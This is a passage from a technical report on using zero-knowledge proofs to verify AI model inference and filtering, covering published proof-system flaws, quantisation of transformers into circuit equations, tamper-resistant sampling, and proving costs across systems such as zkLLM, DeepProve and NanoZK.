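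OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports faults of this kind in six proof systems. To demonstrate them, the security firm challenged readers to get two of the systems to accept a proof of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, though none exists.

| System | What the hash left out | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed values of polynomials | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
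| Nexus | Subtotals that should add up to zero | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | The program's public data, including its output | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Ceno | Totals from memory reads, writes and table look-ups | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
| Expander | Public inputs | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |

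Each repair took one or two lines of code. OtterSec blames the mistake partly on academic papers, which usually describe a live verifier and don't list everything the hash must cover. Large systems are also built in layers, and the developers of one layer may assume that another does the hashing. Because every hash adds computation to a proof, developers are also tempted to leave out values that seem safe to skip.

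A later change to the code can bring the fault back. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) describes a case in the system that protects Starknet, a blockchain network that held about $400 million in users' assets. An AI auditing tool found that the hash omitted one subtotal, then forged a proof of a wrong multiplication that the unmodified verifiers accepted. Sun first wrote that outside auditors had missed the flaw, but later corrected this, because a rewrite had introduced it in June 2026, about eleven months after the version the auditors checked.

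Only Starknet's authorised prover could have exploited the flaw, so Sun concludes that users' assets were never at risk. That safeguard wouldn't help the regulator in the filter example, because the authorised prover there would be the company itself.

Hashing the whole statement fixes this fault, but the proof still relies on the hash behaving like a random function. Earlier attacks on that assumption worked only against protocols designed to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on GKR, a standard protocol that uses sumcheck to check a circuit layer by layer. The attack uses a specially built circuit that computes the hash function itself and so can compute the challenge in advance.

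The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security) that these situations are still "highly contrived", and he doesn't expect the attack to break real systems. That seems right for circuits written in good faith, but it is less reassuring if the company designs the filter's circuit and nobody else reads it.

### A correct proof of a faulty program

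If a program has a bug, a zkVM will prove that the buggy program ran correctly.

In spring 2026, Google's Quantum AI group claimed to have a more efficient quantum circuit for a key step in breaking elliptic curve cryptography. The group didn't want to publish the circuit, so it wrote a program that tested the circuit on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources it used. It then ran the program on SP1 and published the proof.

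About two weeks later, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a proof of even better results, which Google's own verifier accepted:

| | Google's two circuits | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17 million each | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 and 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates (a costly kind of operation) | 2.1 million and 2.7 million | 0 |

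The security firm, Trail of Bits, had no better quantum circuit. Google's program didn't check that every operation in the hidden circuit had a valid code, and one invalid code made the program carry out the operation without counting it. The forged circuit really used 5,980,691 Toffoli gates. The program also didn't check that a gate's inputs and output were different qubits, which let the firm erase qubits in a way a quantum circuit can't. SP1 and Groth16 worked correctly. Google has since fixed the program, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims still stand.

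An AI company that runs its filter on a zkVM could do the same thing. If the program reads the hidden weights without checking their format, the company can look for malformed weights that make the program skip the comparison with the threshold. Trail of Bits supposes that Google left out the format check to reduce the work of proving, and a company proving a much larger computation would be under even more pressure to reduce it.

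The flaw can also be in the zkVM. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt’s Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* describes how Jolt's verifier took a polynomial's value from the proof without checking that it was correct. This is like accepting the false answer of −24 in the earlier KZG example. Jolt's developers have fixed the flaw. A compiler could cause a similar problem if it deleted an equation that it wrongly classified as redundant, and the developer's source code would still look correct.

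### The right check with the wrong key

With a zkVM, the verification key or a separate identifier identifies the program that ran. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, used SP1 to prove that someone has a valid proof of a mathematical theorem. They explain that their key is a hash of the proof-checking program, so a dishonest prover can't substitute a rigged version. This works only if the verifier already knows which key to expect. If the regulator's software accepts whatever key arrives with the proof, the company can send a valid proof for a program that gives every answer a score of 0.1.

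Professional developers make this kind of mistake too. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), a review of a Google library for zero-knowledge proofs, lists 13 issues. One of the two most serious was that the library loaded circuits without checking their identifiers.

After any repair, the regulator also has to withdraw the faulty program's key, because the forged quantum proof will always pass under the key for Google's original program. The regulator should then decide what to do about the proofs it has already accepted.

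### Remedies and their limits

Auditors found 101 of the 141 flaws that Chaliasos and colleagues collected, so audits help. But an audit covers only one version of the code, as the Starknet case shows, and may not cover the keys. zkSecurity admits that the mistake at Veil and Foom could have happened to one of its own clients, because deployment is often outside an audit's scope. An audit report is therefore useful to the regulator only if it names the exact version of the circuit and the verification key, and the company still uses both.

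Some audits are also short. zkSecurity's *Zcash Orchard* (2026) reports a one-week review by two consultants after the discovery in Orchard. AI tools make it cheaper to keep checking, and they found the flaws in both Orchard and Starknet. Attackers and companies that want to cheat can use the same tools.

Another remedy is to require two proofs of the same statement from independently built proof systems, so that a cheater has to break both. This takes more work, and it doesn't help if the developers of both systems worked from the same faulty description of the rule. OtterSec's findings also suggest that separate teams can make the same mistake. An independent firm could make the proofs instead. It would have less reason to cheat, but in the usual arrangement the AI company would have to show it the model's weights.

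Public ceremonies protect against secrets that survive the setup, provided they cover every phase. They don't prevent a missing equation or an incomplete hash. Systems such as STARKs don't need a ceremony, but they are just as vulnerable to those other faults.

The most thorough remedy for circuit flaws is a machine-checked proof. A developer writes a specification in ordinary mathematics, such as "the output is at most 10", then proves in a language such as Lean that any values satisfying the circuit equations also satisfy the specification. Lean checks every step. For the neuron without its range check, no such proof exists, because an output of 12 satisfies the equations but breaks the specification.

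The developer must also prove completeness. zkSecurity's *zk.golf* points out that a circuit containing only the equation 1 = 0 is sound, because nobody can prove anything with it. The firm asked Opus 4.7 to write a circuit for the core of SHA-256 and prove it both sound and complete. The model took a couple of nights and needed some guidance, but nobody had to trust it, because Lean checked the proofs. Shielded Labs, which had hired Hornby to look for flaws in Zcash, is starting a project to formally verify the Orchard circuit.

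A proof system can be faulty even when its circuits have been formally verified. Singh (2026), in *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)*, found that a prover could reuse an old proof with a different public input. The developers had formally verified the circuits, but the fault was in the code that computed the challenges. StarkWare, which develops Starknet's proof system, had also verified some of its circuits in Lean, and this didn't prevent the flaw in its hash.

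People also have to check the specification, which is much shorter and easier to read than the circuit. If somebody types 100 instead of 10 as the limit, Lean will accept a correct proof that the circuit enforces a limit of 100.

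## Expressing neural network inference as circuit equations

The neuron in the earlier example had two weights, and its circuit needed 20 equations without the fingerprint. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use as a test case, has about 124 million weights. According to *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), a single run of GPT-2 takes more than 100 million multiplications. The model also needs exponentials and square roots, but circuit equations can only add and multiply. If the company's filter is a language model, someone has to rewrite all these operations as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, and the regulator's proof will be about the rewritten model.

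### What one layer computes

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. A typical layer updates these lists as follows:

1. It rescales each token's activations to a standard size (normalisation).
2. It multiplies them by three weight matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value.
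3. It multiplies each token's query by the keys of that token and the earlier ones to get scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, and the layer mixes the tokens' values in those proportions. This step is called attention.
4. It multiplies the mixture by another weight matrix and adds the result to the original activations.
5. It normalises again, multiplies by a weight matrix, applies GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), multiplies by one more matrix and adds the result to the activations.

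The additions are easy to prove. The matrix products are hard because they contain so many multiplications, and softmax, GELU and normalisation are hard because they aren't made only of additions and multiplications.

### Checking a matrix product at a random point

Multiplying an m × d matrix by a d × n matrix gives m × n results, each of which is a sum of d products. If each multiplication needs its own equation, the circuit needs m × d × n equations for them. In Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, computing the queries for 2,048 tokens in one layer takes 2,048 × 16,384 × 16,384 multiplications, or about 550 billion.

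Sumcheck avoids this. The prover multiplies the matrices in the ordinary way, and the verifier tests the finished product at a random point. Suppose the company claims that

| | Row 0 | Row 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, the activations | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B, the weights | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C, their product | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The protocol treats rows 0 and 1 as two points on a line, so it can also calculate a "row 2" or a "row 500". The rows of A differ by (2, 2), so row 2 is (1, 2) + 2 × (2, 2) = (5, 6). Columns work the same way, and column 3 of B is (8, 10).

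1. The prover commits to the three matrices.
2. The verifier picks a random position, say row 2 and column 3. The extended value of C there is 100. If C is the true product, this equals row 2 of A times column 3 of B, which is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.
3. The verifier doesn't compute that sum. Instead, the prover draws a line through 5 and 6, which is 5 + k, and one through 8 and 10, which is 8 + 2k. It sends their product, g(k) = 2k² + 18k + 40. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
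4. The verifier picks a random k, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. The prover opens its commitments to show that A has the extended value 9 at row 2, column 4, and that B has 16 at row 4, column 3. Since 9 × 16 = 144, the verifier accepts.

If the company had written 51 instead of 50 in C, the value in step 2 would be 106, and the prover would need a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Adding 3 to the true polynomial would work, but then g(4) would be 147, while the openings still give 144. As with the neuron's polynomials, a false polynomial has almost no chance of matching the true one at a random point in a large field.

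If each sum has 16,384 terms instead of two, step 3 takes 14 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms and 16,384 is 2¹⁴. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover's extra work then grows with the size of the matrices, not the number of multiplications.

The prover must also mask the opened values, as in Plonk, because the 16 in step 4 is a combination of secret weights. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mask, a random polynomial that is zero at the real rows and columns.

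GKR, the layer-by-layer protocol that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked, turns a claim about a layer's output into a claim about its input, and repeats this until it reaches the committed weights and the original text. NanoZK, a system for language models, instead uses one equation per multiplication, or about 8.4 million for the attention products of a 128-token text with 256 activations per token. Wang leaves sumcheck to later work.

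### Tables for the other functions

A polynomial can approximate GELU, but a poor choice can make the model much less accurate. Wang found that a simple degree-7 polynomial more than doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Other systems have done much better with polynomials fitted to the model's actual range of values.

The common alternative is a lookup table, a fixed list of inputs and outputs. The prover shows that every pair it used is somewhere in the list. Suppose the designer packs each row into one number, the table holds 1, 4 and 9, and the prover used 4, 9 and 4. In LogUp, a widely used lookup argument, the prover commits to how often it used each row (0, 2 and 1 times), and the verifier checks at a random X that

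1/(X − 4) + 1/(X − 9) + 1/(X − 4) = 0/(X − 1) + 2/(X − 4) + 1/(X − 9).

At X = 10, both sides are 4/3. If the prover had used 5, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(X − 5), and no set of counts could make the two sides equal except at a few values of X.

The prover's work depends on the number of lookups and the size of the table. A table for 16-bit inputs has 65,536 rows, one for 24-bit inputs has 16.8 million, and one for 32-bit inputs would have 4.3 billion. Designers therefore split large values. To show that 1,000,000 fits into 32 bits, the prover writes it as 15 × 65,536 + 16,960 and looks up 15 and 16,960 in a table of the numbers from 0 to 65,535.

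Exponentials can also be split into smaller lookups, because e⁻⁵·³⁷ is e⁻⁵ × e⁻⁰·³⁷. One table for 21 whole numbers and another for 100 hundredths can replace a single table of 2,001 rows. GELU and the inverse square root can't be split this way. NanoZK stores 2,048 points of GELU and 1,024 of the inverse square root, and its circuit interpolates linearly between neighbouring points.

Softmax takes several of these steps. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the prover subtracts the largest score, which leaves 0, −1 and −2, and looks up the exponentials 1, 0.368 and 0.135. These add up to 1.503. The prover then looks up the reciprocal of that sum, 0.665, and multiplies each exponential by it to get the fractions 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

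The circuit must check that the prover subtracted the largest score from each score. NanoZK's table of exponentials stops at −8 and treats anything lower as −8. If a dishonest prover could subtract 12 from scores of 2, 1 and 0, the results would be −10, −11 and −12. The table would treat all three as −8, so the three tokens would get equal attention.

Normalisation needs one lookup per token. RMSNorm, a common version, divides each activation by the square root of the average squared activation. For activations of 3 and 4, the average square is 12.5 and its inverse square root is 0.283, so the results are 0.849 and 1.131 before the layer multiplies them by learned weights.

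### Fractions as whole numbers

Fractional weights and activations have to become integers before they can enter a finite field. Quantisation converts them by counting in multiples of a chosen scale. A weight of 0.37 becomes 37 at a scale of 0.01, and an activation of 2.4 becomes 48 at a scale of 0.05. Their product is 37 × 48 = 1,776 at a scale of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which represents 0.888.

The scale shrinks with every multiplication, so the integers would soon become enormous if the circuit didn't rescale them. If the next step expects a scale of 0.02, which is 40 times the current scale, the circuit has to divide 1,776 by 40 and round. But division in a finite field never rounds, and it would usually give a huge, useless number.

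The prover therefore supplies the quotient 44 and the remainder 16. The circuit checks that 1,776 = 40 × 44 + 16, that the remainder lies between 0 and 39, and that the quotient is in its normal range. Without the check on the remainder, the prover could claim a quotient of 10 and a remainder of 1,376. The quotient 44 stands for 0.88, so this step loses 0.008.

The integers must also be small enough for the field. Many fast proof systems use BabyBear, a field whose prime is 2,013,265,921, and treat numbers in its upper half as negative. The product 30,000 × 30,000 = 900,000,000 fits in the lower half, but the sum of two such products is 1,800,000,000, which represents −213,265,921. The equations still hold, so the company would get a valid proof of a wrong sum. The designer must either choose scales that prevent this overflow or split each value across several field elements, which adds many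 equations.

### How much precision a language model needs

Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, tested these choices on nine language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion parameters. They fixed the scales in advance, using the largest activations recorded on eight text samples, because choosing new scales for every input takes a lot of computation in a circuit.

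Weights could be rounded more coarsely than activations. Perplexity stayed within about 1.2 times its original value with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, but rose more than tenfold for most models with 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Most models needed activations of at least 12 or 14 bits.

The lookup tables could do even more damage. With 16-bit tables throughout, GPT-2 Small performed normally, but several larger models became useless. Yoon and colleagues traced the fault to the inverse square root in RMSNorm. At one point in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs to this function ranged from 0 to 65,461, so a 16-bit table, with 65,536 rows, had about one row per whole number. The circuit rounded 66% of the inputs to zero. Inputs of 0.01 and 0.25 should give 10 and 2, but both would get the result for zero. A 24-bit table for the layers' main normalisation steps was enough to fix all four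 models below.

| Model | Perplexity with 16-bit tables | With a 24-bit table for normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,127 times normal | 1.000 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,497 times | 0.999 times |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5 times | 1.000 times |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 131 times | 1.001 times |

("Normal" here means the same model with 16-bit weights and activations but exact functions.)

This also casts doubt on accuracy claims based on small models. NanoZK's table for the inverse square root stops at 64, which Wang found ample for the models he tested, but that range would be far too small for Qwen2.5-7B.

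Lowering the precision barely reduced proving time. Proving GPT-2 Small took 102 to 110 seconds at every setting from 8 to 16 bits, because the circuit performs the same number of operations and lookups at any integer size. Shrinking the lookup tables for GELU and softmax's exponential from 16 bits to 8 also made no real difference, but enlarging them to 24 bits made the proof 2.6 times slower. A company therefore has little reason to prove a lower-precision version of its model, as long as the higher-precision numbers don't overflow the field.

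Quantisation greatly reduces proving time. For one token and one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, proving the multiplications by weight matrices took 95 seconds with integers. Extrapolating from eight columns of each matrix, Yoon and colleagues estimate that it would take almost 34 hours with floating-point numbers, the format that GPUs normally use. A floating-point number has an exponent, like scientific notation, so the circuit must align, add and round at every step.

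The accuracy results come from simulating the large models in ordinary machine-learning software, not from proved runs. Some steps, including the attention scores, stayed in floating point. The simulation also adds rounding errors, which on nine matrix products from GPT-2 Small were 0.17% with 16-bit floating point, more than the 0.07% error from 16-bit quantisation. The results are therefore good evidence about which settings fail badly, but weaker evidence that a proved model would match the original closely.

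### The proved model and the model that answered

A close match between the floating-point and integer versions of a model may not be enough. Suppose the rule requires a score below 0.2, and the company screens its answers with the original floating-point filter but makes its proofs with an integer version. If an answer scores 0.204 on the original and 0.198 on the integer version, the company can send it with a valid proof that it passed, even though the original filter rejected it.

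Conversely, an honest company may be unable to prove that the integer model produced the answer its user received. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one a model picks, and all the text after that may differ.

Perplexity is an average, so it can hide such differences. Yoon and colleagues compared 12-bit and 16-bit versions of five models. In all five, the 12-bit version matched the original's next-token probabilities less closely than the 16-bit version did, even where its perplexity looked acceptable.

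The cleanest solution is to make the integer model the official one, so that its output determines which answers go out and the commitment covers its weights and scales. That should be practical for a small filter. For a large model, Xia and colleagues suggest choosing a number format that suits both the hardware and the proof. If every sum stays below the field's prime, the integer circuits that run the model can also produce the witness.

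Another problem with floating-point models is that the same model can give different results on different machines, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPUs usually add in the more precise FP32 format, which has the same problem with larger numbers.

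The order of addition depends on how a GPU divides up the work. That can vary between GPU models, between runs on one GPU, and with the number of requests the server processes together. Integers don't have this problem, because their sum is the same in any order.

### A proposal to prove the GPU's own arithmetic

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes checking floating-point arithmetic directly to show that the GPUs used to train a very large model performed a declared sequence of operations.

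Sumcheck fails on these numbers because it relies on exact algebra. A matrix product that a GPU has computed and rounded correctly doesn't satisfy the exact equation, so the verifier would reject honest work. Proving every operation would be exact but far too expensive, so the proposal relies on samples:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to its data, its starting weights and a description of the model.
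2. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values in each layer. Separate devices hash the traffic between machines, so the trainer can't simply invent a consistent set of values for a run that never took place.
3. The auditor later picks a training step and some random entries of its matrices. The trainer repeats the step on its GPUs and gives the values to a zkVM as part of the witness.
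4. The zkVM checks that the values match the Merkle roots, then recalculates the sampled entries under the rules of BF16 and FP32. Special circuits for each operation split a number into its sign, exponent and digits.

GELU is simpler to handle in BF16 than with integers, because BF16 has only 65,536 possible values and a table can hold the exact GELU of every one.

If 1% of a matrix's entries were wrong, an auditor who sampled 4,605 entries would have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing the fault. But the matrix of queries in the Llama example has 33.6 million entries, and if the trainer altered just one, the auditor would have about a 1 in 7,300 chance of sampling it. Sumcheck would catch that change almost every time. Sampling may be good enough for estimating how much computation a training run used, but it is a poor way to show that one answer passed a filter, because one altered number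 could change the score.

General zkVMs already exist, and GPUs can repeat a calculation exactly if the trainer chooses the right settings. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that these settings slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs by 1.6 to 8.2%. The special floating-point circuits exist only as a design, and the figure of about 90 equations per multiplication and addition is an estimate. Each type of GPU would need its own circuits, because GPU types add and round differently.

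According to the paper, nobody has yet made a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that tells the trainer how to adjust the weights, for a full language model in its original floating-point arithmetic. The paper calls this its riskiest milestone and estimates that a working prototype of the whole system is about 36 months away. Even honest trainers would fail some checks, because hardware faults flip bits at random, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size.

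### Proving a whole answer

A filter runs once per answer, but a model that writes the answer runs once per token, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. Proving every run from scratch would repeat a lot of work. For a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 500, the proofs would cover 100 tokens, then 101, and so on up to 599, for a total of 174,750.

Servers store each token's key and value in every layer in a key-value cache, so they don't have to recompute them for later tokens. A proof has to show where the cached numbers came from. Otherwise the company could swap in the cache from another conversation, and the output would seem to come from a different prompt.

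Xia and colleagues describe newer systems that prove the whole answer at once. The company already knows the text when it makes the proof, so the prover can process all 599 tokens in one pass and show that the model's prediction at each position led to the next token. This needs no separate cache, but the larger proof takes more memory. zkComposer, a system by Sanjaya and colleagues, can instead split the text into stretches. It commits to the keys and values from each stretch, and the proofs for later stretches must use those commitments.

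### Random choices that the company can't steer

Language models usually pick tokens at random. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.1. The server draws a number from 0 to 999 and picks "yes" if the number is below 600, "no" if it is from 600 to 899 and "maybe" if it is 900 or above. If the server draws 720, the circuit can confirm the choice of "no" with two range checks, one on 720 − 600 and one on 899 − 720.

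If the company chose 720 itself, these checks prove only that the model could have produced the text. The company could have picked 950 to get "maybe", and by picking the number for every token, it could write almost any text and still pass the checks.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token, removes the problem, but it changes the model's style and may not be how the model runs for users. Another option is to derive all the random numbers from one starting value, the seed, and make the company commit to it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list committed seeds among the extensions their design would need for reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own output. But the company could try many seeds beforehand and commit to the one that gives the answer it wants.

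To prevent that, the user can supply part of the randomness. For each request, the company commits to a secret random number before the user sends one. The circuit hashes both numbers with the token's position to get each draw. The company can't predict the result before it commits, and can't change its number afterwards. It could still pretend the connection failed and ask the user for a new number, so the regulator's records should include abandoned requests.

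### Joining the proofs of separate layers

A single circuit for a whole model may need more memory than the prover has, so some systems prove each layer or group of layers separately. The verifier then has to check that each proof starts from the values the previous one produced. Suppose that, for the simplified filter from earlier, one proof covers the calculation of a secret score and another covers the comparison with the limit of 20. Without this check, the company could give a valid proof that it calculated the bad answer's score of 25, then a valid proof that 17 is below 20, and the bad answer would pass.

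The verifier can't compare the scores directly without learning them. Comparing two separate commitments doesn't work either if each proof adds its own random mask, because the commitments then differ even when the hidden numbers are identical. zkComposer therefore makes one masked commitment to the activations at each boundary, and both neighbouring proofs must open it. If the commitment is binding, the output of one part has to be the input of the next. The prover makes these commitments in order and can then work on all the proofs at once.

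Each opening reveals one masked value, so the mask needs enough randomness to cover every opening. An ordinary boundary needs two openings, one for each neighbour. If a later part of the network also uses the same activations, the boundary needs a third opening, and a mask designed for two could leak information about the activations. The prover can count the openings in advance from the model's design.

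NanoZK joins its layers in a similar way. Each layer's circuit checks that the secret input and output activations match their public commitments, and that the weights match the model's published Merkle root. The layer's number is also public, which stops the company from using one layer's proof in place of another's.

A chain of SHA-256 hashes then fixes the order of the commitments. NanoZK's summary features this chain prominently, but the verifier computes the hashes outside the circuits, from public data, so the hashes can't be used to check what a commitment contains. If a developer kept the chain but left out the checks inside the circuits, every hash would still match even if each layer worked on unrelated numbers.

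Wang also lets an auditor save time by verifying the proofs of only some layers. The auditor wouldn't detect cheating in the others, so it has to choose the layers at random after the company has published all its commitments. If the company knew the auditor always skipped layer 7, it could put any numbers into that layer's output, and the proof for layer 8 would still verify.

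## What proving inference costs, and what cheaper checks give up

Even with sumcheck, lookup tables and well-chosen integers, proving that a model ran correctly takes far longer than running it. Xia and colleagues, who surveyed the published systems and timed six provers, cite slowdowns of 24 to about 1,000 times. A company that attached a proof to every answer would have to pay for the extra computation, so the regulator should know how much requiring proofs would cost and what it would lose by accepting a cheaper check.

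### Published costs

Proving has become much faster. In 2024 a system called ZKML took 67 minutes to prove one run of GPT-2 on a CPU server, according to Wang's paper on NanoZK. A year later, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a system that took 21.8 seconds. Most of the figures below come from the survey by Xia and colleagues, but those for NanoZK and the size of zkGPT's proof come from Wang.

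| System | What one proof covers | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 803 s, or 0.39 s per token | Under 200 KB | Not listed |
| zkGPT | One pass, probably over 32 tokens | GPT-2 | CPU server | 21.8 s, or 0.68 s per token | 101 KB | Not listed |
| DeepProve | A prompt and the whole reply | GPT-2 | CPU servers | 0.34 to 0.47 s per token | Not listed | 1 to 3.7 s |
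| DeepProve | The same | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | CPU servers | 0.69 to 0.94 s per token | 12.7 to 18.1 MB | 1 to 3.7 s |
| zkAgent | A whole reply, 512 tokens | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.30 s per generated token | Not listed | Not listed |
| NanoZK | One layer | Test model with 128 activations per token | One CPU | 94 s | 5.7 KB | About 1.8 s |

zkLLM and zkGPT prove one pass over a text that already exists, which is all the company's filter needs. If the company used zkLLM to prove a separate pass for every token that a model writes, and each took the published 803 seconds, a 500-token reply would need more than four days of proving. DeepProve and zkAgent avoid this by proving the finished text in one go.

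The seconds per token don't show which system is fastest, because the systems ran different models on different processors, with different text lengths and levels of precision and security. The token counts can also be uncertain. The zkGPT paper doesn't state a length, so Xia and colleagues worked out the 32 tokens from the sizes of zkGPT's matrices.

The systems' reported proving times also start at different points. Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on their own 24-thread server and got 57.1 tokens per minute for the Gemma model, close to the published rate of 64. At that rate, proving 512 tokens takes about nine minutes. But the whole job took almost 27 minutes (1,615 seconds), because the prover first had to run the quantised model and record every intermediate value. DeepProve starts timing the proof after that step, which took 67% of the time here and far less on a GPU.

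Xia and colleagues repeated zkLLM's measurement and got a slower result. One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 47.8 seconds for 2,048 tokens, which would make about 25.5 minutes for all 32 layers. The published time for a model almost twice as large is just over 13 minutes. They don't treat this as a failed replication, because they used a different type of A100 and a refactored version of the code. A more serious problem is that this version didn't tie the weights to the claim, so the check still passed when they changed only the weights. A company would have to fix this before the regulator could rely on the proofs, and the fix would presumably add to the time.

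NanoZK's figures for GPT-2's size are projections. Wang timed complete layers with up to 128 activations per token, but GPT-2 has 768, and at 256 a complete layer needed more than the machine's 64 GB of memory. From the measured trend and an assumed GPU speed-up, Wang projects that proving would take about 68 seconds per layer, or 14 minutes for GPT-2's twelve layers one after another. The proofs would total only 83 KB, but checking them would take about six minutes, or 30 seconds with twelve threads.

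ZK-DeepSeek, by a different Wang, aims at a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Wang says the design can support the full model. The system cuts each matrix product into pieces, proves each piece, and merges the proofs in pairs until one remains. The final proof's size and checking time don't depend on the size of the model. This mainly helps the verifier, since the prover still has to prove and merge all the pieces. The prover can reuse its proofs about the weights, which don't change from one prompt to the next.

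### An unreviewed claim of 53 tokens per second

Attestable, an Israeli start-up, claims to prove 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 GPU, by far the fastest figure in the survey. That would be about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM, on a model more than twice as large.

The figure comes from the company's blog, and Xia and colleagues mark it as a vendor's claim that has not been peer reviewed. Several of the founders have relevant experience from StarkWare, according to Globes' *Former SSI engineer founds AI startup in Tel Aviv* (2026), which also reports that the company raised nearly $20 million before it had a product.

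noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis by a technology firm, compares Attestable's launch announcement in August 2026 with its technical post. The announcement says that practical zero-knowledge proofs were "considered impossible" and that the company solved the problem. The technical post is more cautious and calls the measurements "alpha results". It gives

- 53 tokens per second for one sequence of 16,000 tokens, and 77 for four sequences of 4,000 tokens together,
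- proofs of 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, which a CPU checks in 157 to 648 milliseconds,
- a limit of 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of what the model itself can read, and
- matrix products in integers, with floating-point numbers for the other functions.

The post doesn't give the total proving time or the memory the prover needs. If 53 tokens per second covers the whole job, a sequence of 16,000 tokens takes about five minutes. If that rate leaves out a step, as DeepProve's timer does, the job takes longer. The post also doesn't name the proof system or its settings, so outsiders can't check the claim that breaking a proof would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. As of 12 August, noze found nothing public that would let anyone repeat the measurements.

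To confirm the claim, Attestable would have to publish its verifier, its circuit and a description of the proof system that cryptographers could review. Someone outside the company would then time the prover on an H100, from the finished text to the finished proof. They should also check that the proof fails when a token in the reply is changed and, separately, when a weight in the model is changed. Timing alone isn't enough, because a verifier may accept proofs made with the wrong weights, as the zkLLM code that accepted any weights did.

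The claim may well be true. Proofs of several megabytes would be consistent with a hash-based system, and Xia and colleagues found such a system faster than two based on elliptic curves for proving the same transformer layer. But noze rightly warns against measuring progress by comparing Attestable's rate with older ones, such as the 150 seconds per token that a preprint reports for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one processor core.

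### Where the time goes

A prover for a neural network has to compute the intermediate values, commit to them, run the sumchecks and lookups, and open its commitments. Xia and colleagues wanted to know which job takes longest, and the answer was different for almost every system:

| Prover | Workload | Largest cost | Share of proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One layer, 1,024 tokens | Openings | 35.9% |
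| zkLLM | One layer, 2,048 tokens | Computing the intermediate values | 44.0% |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, 64 tokens | Openings | 46.7% |
| ZKTorch | Part of one layer | Commitments | 56.3% |
| Expander | One layer | Sumchecks | 80 to 85% |

Only part of the proving work grows with the length of the text. The weights are the same for every text, but a longer text has more activations, and the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length. In measurements of VeriLoRA, which proves that a provider fine-tuned a model correctly, opening the commitments to the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 seconds at every length. Opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for 64 tokens and 54.6 seconds for 2,048.

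Short texts take longer to prove per token. VeriLoRA's whole proof took 38 seconds for 64 tokens (0.59 seconds per token) but 253 seconds for 2,048 tokens (0.12 seconds per token). A company with many short answers could save work by proving them together and opening the weights once for the whole batch. It can also commit to the weights once and reuse that commitment until it changes the model. For DeepProve, this one-time preparation took 295 to 460 seconds, longer than the 270 seconds it took to prove a 64-token text.

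When one part of a proof gets faster, the other parts take up a larger share of the time. Suppose a proof takes 100 seconds, 40 of them spent on sumchecks. Making the sumchecks eight times faster cuts those 40 seconds to 5, but the other 60 don't change, so the proof takes 65 seconds and is only about 1.5 times faster. This is roughly what happened with Chimera, a prover that moves sumchecks to a GPU. Its sumchecks became almost 8 times faster, but its whole proofs became only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster because the commitments were now the bottleneck.

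Software optimizations can also cancel each other out. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM, one after another. Keeping the prover running instead of restarting it for each stage saved 2.3 seconds. A method of summing elliptic curve points that is faster for large sums slowed the proof by 1.3 seconds, because some of zkLLM's sums are small. A new way of computing the intermediate values slowed it by another 2.2 seconds, and keeping those values on the GPU instead of the disk saved 1.3. Together, the four changes reduced the proof time from 29.1 seconds to 29.0.

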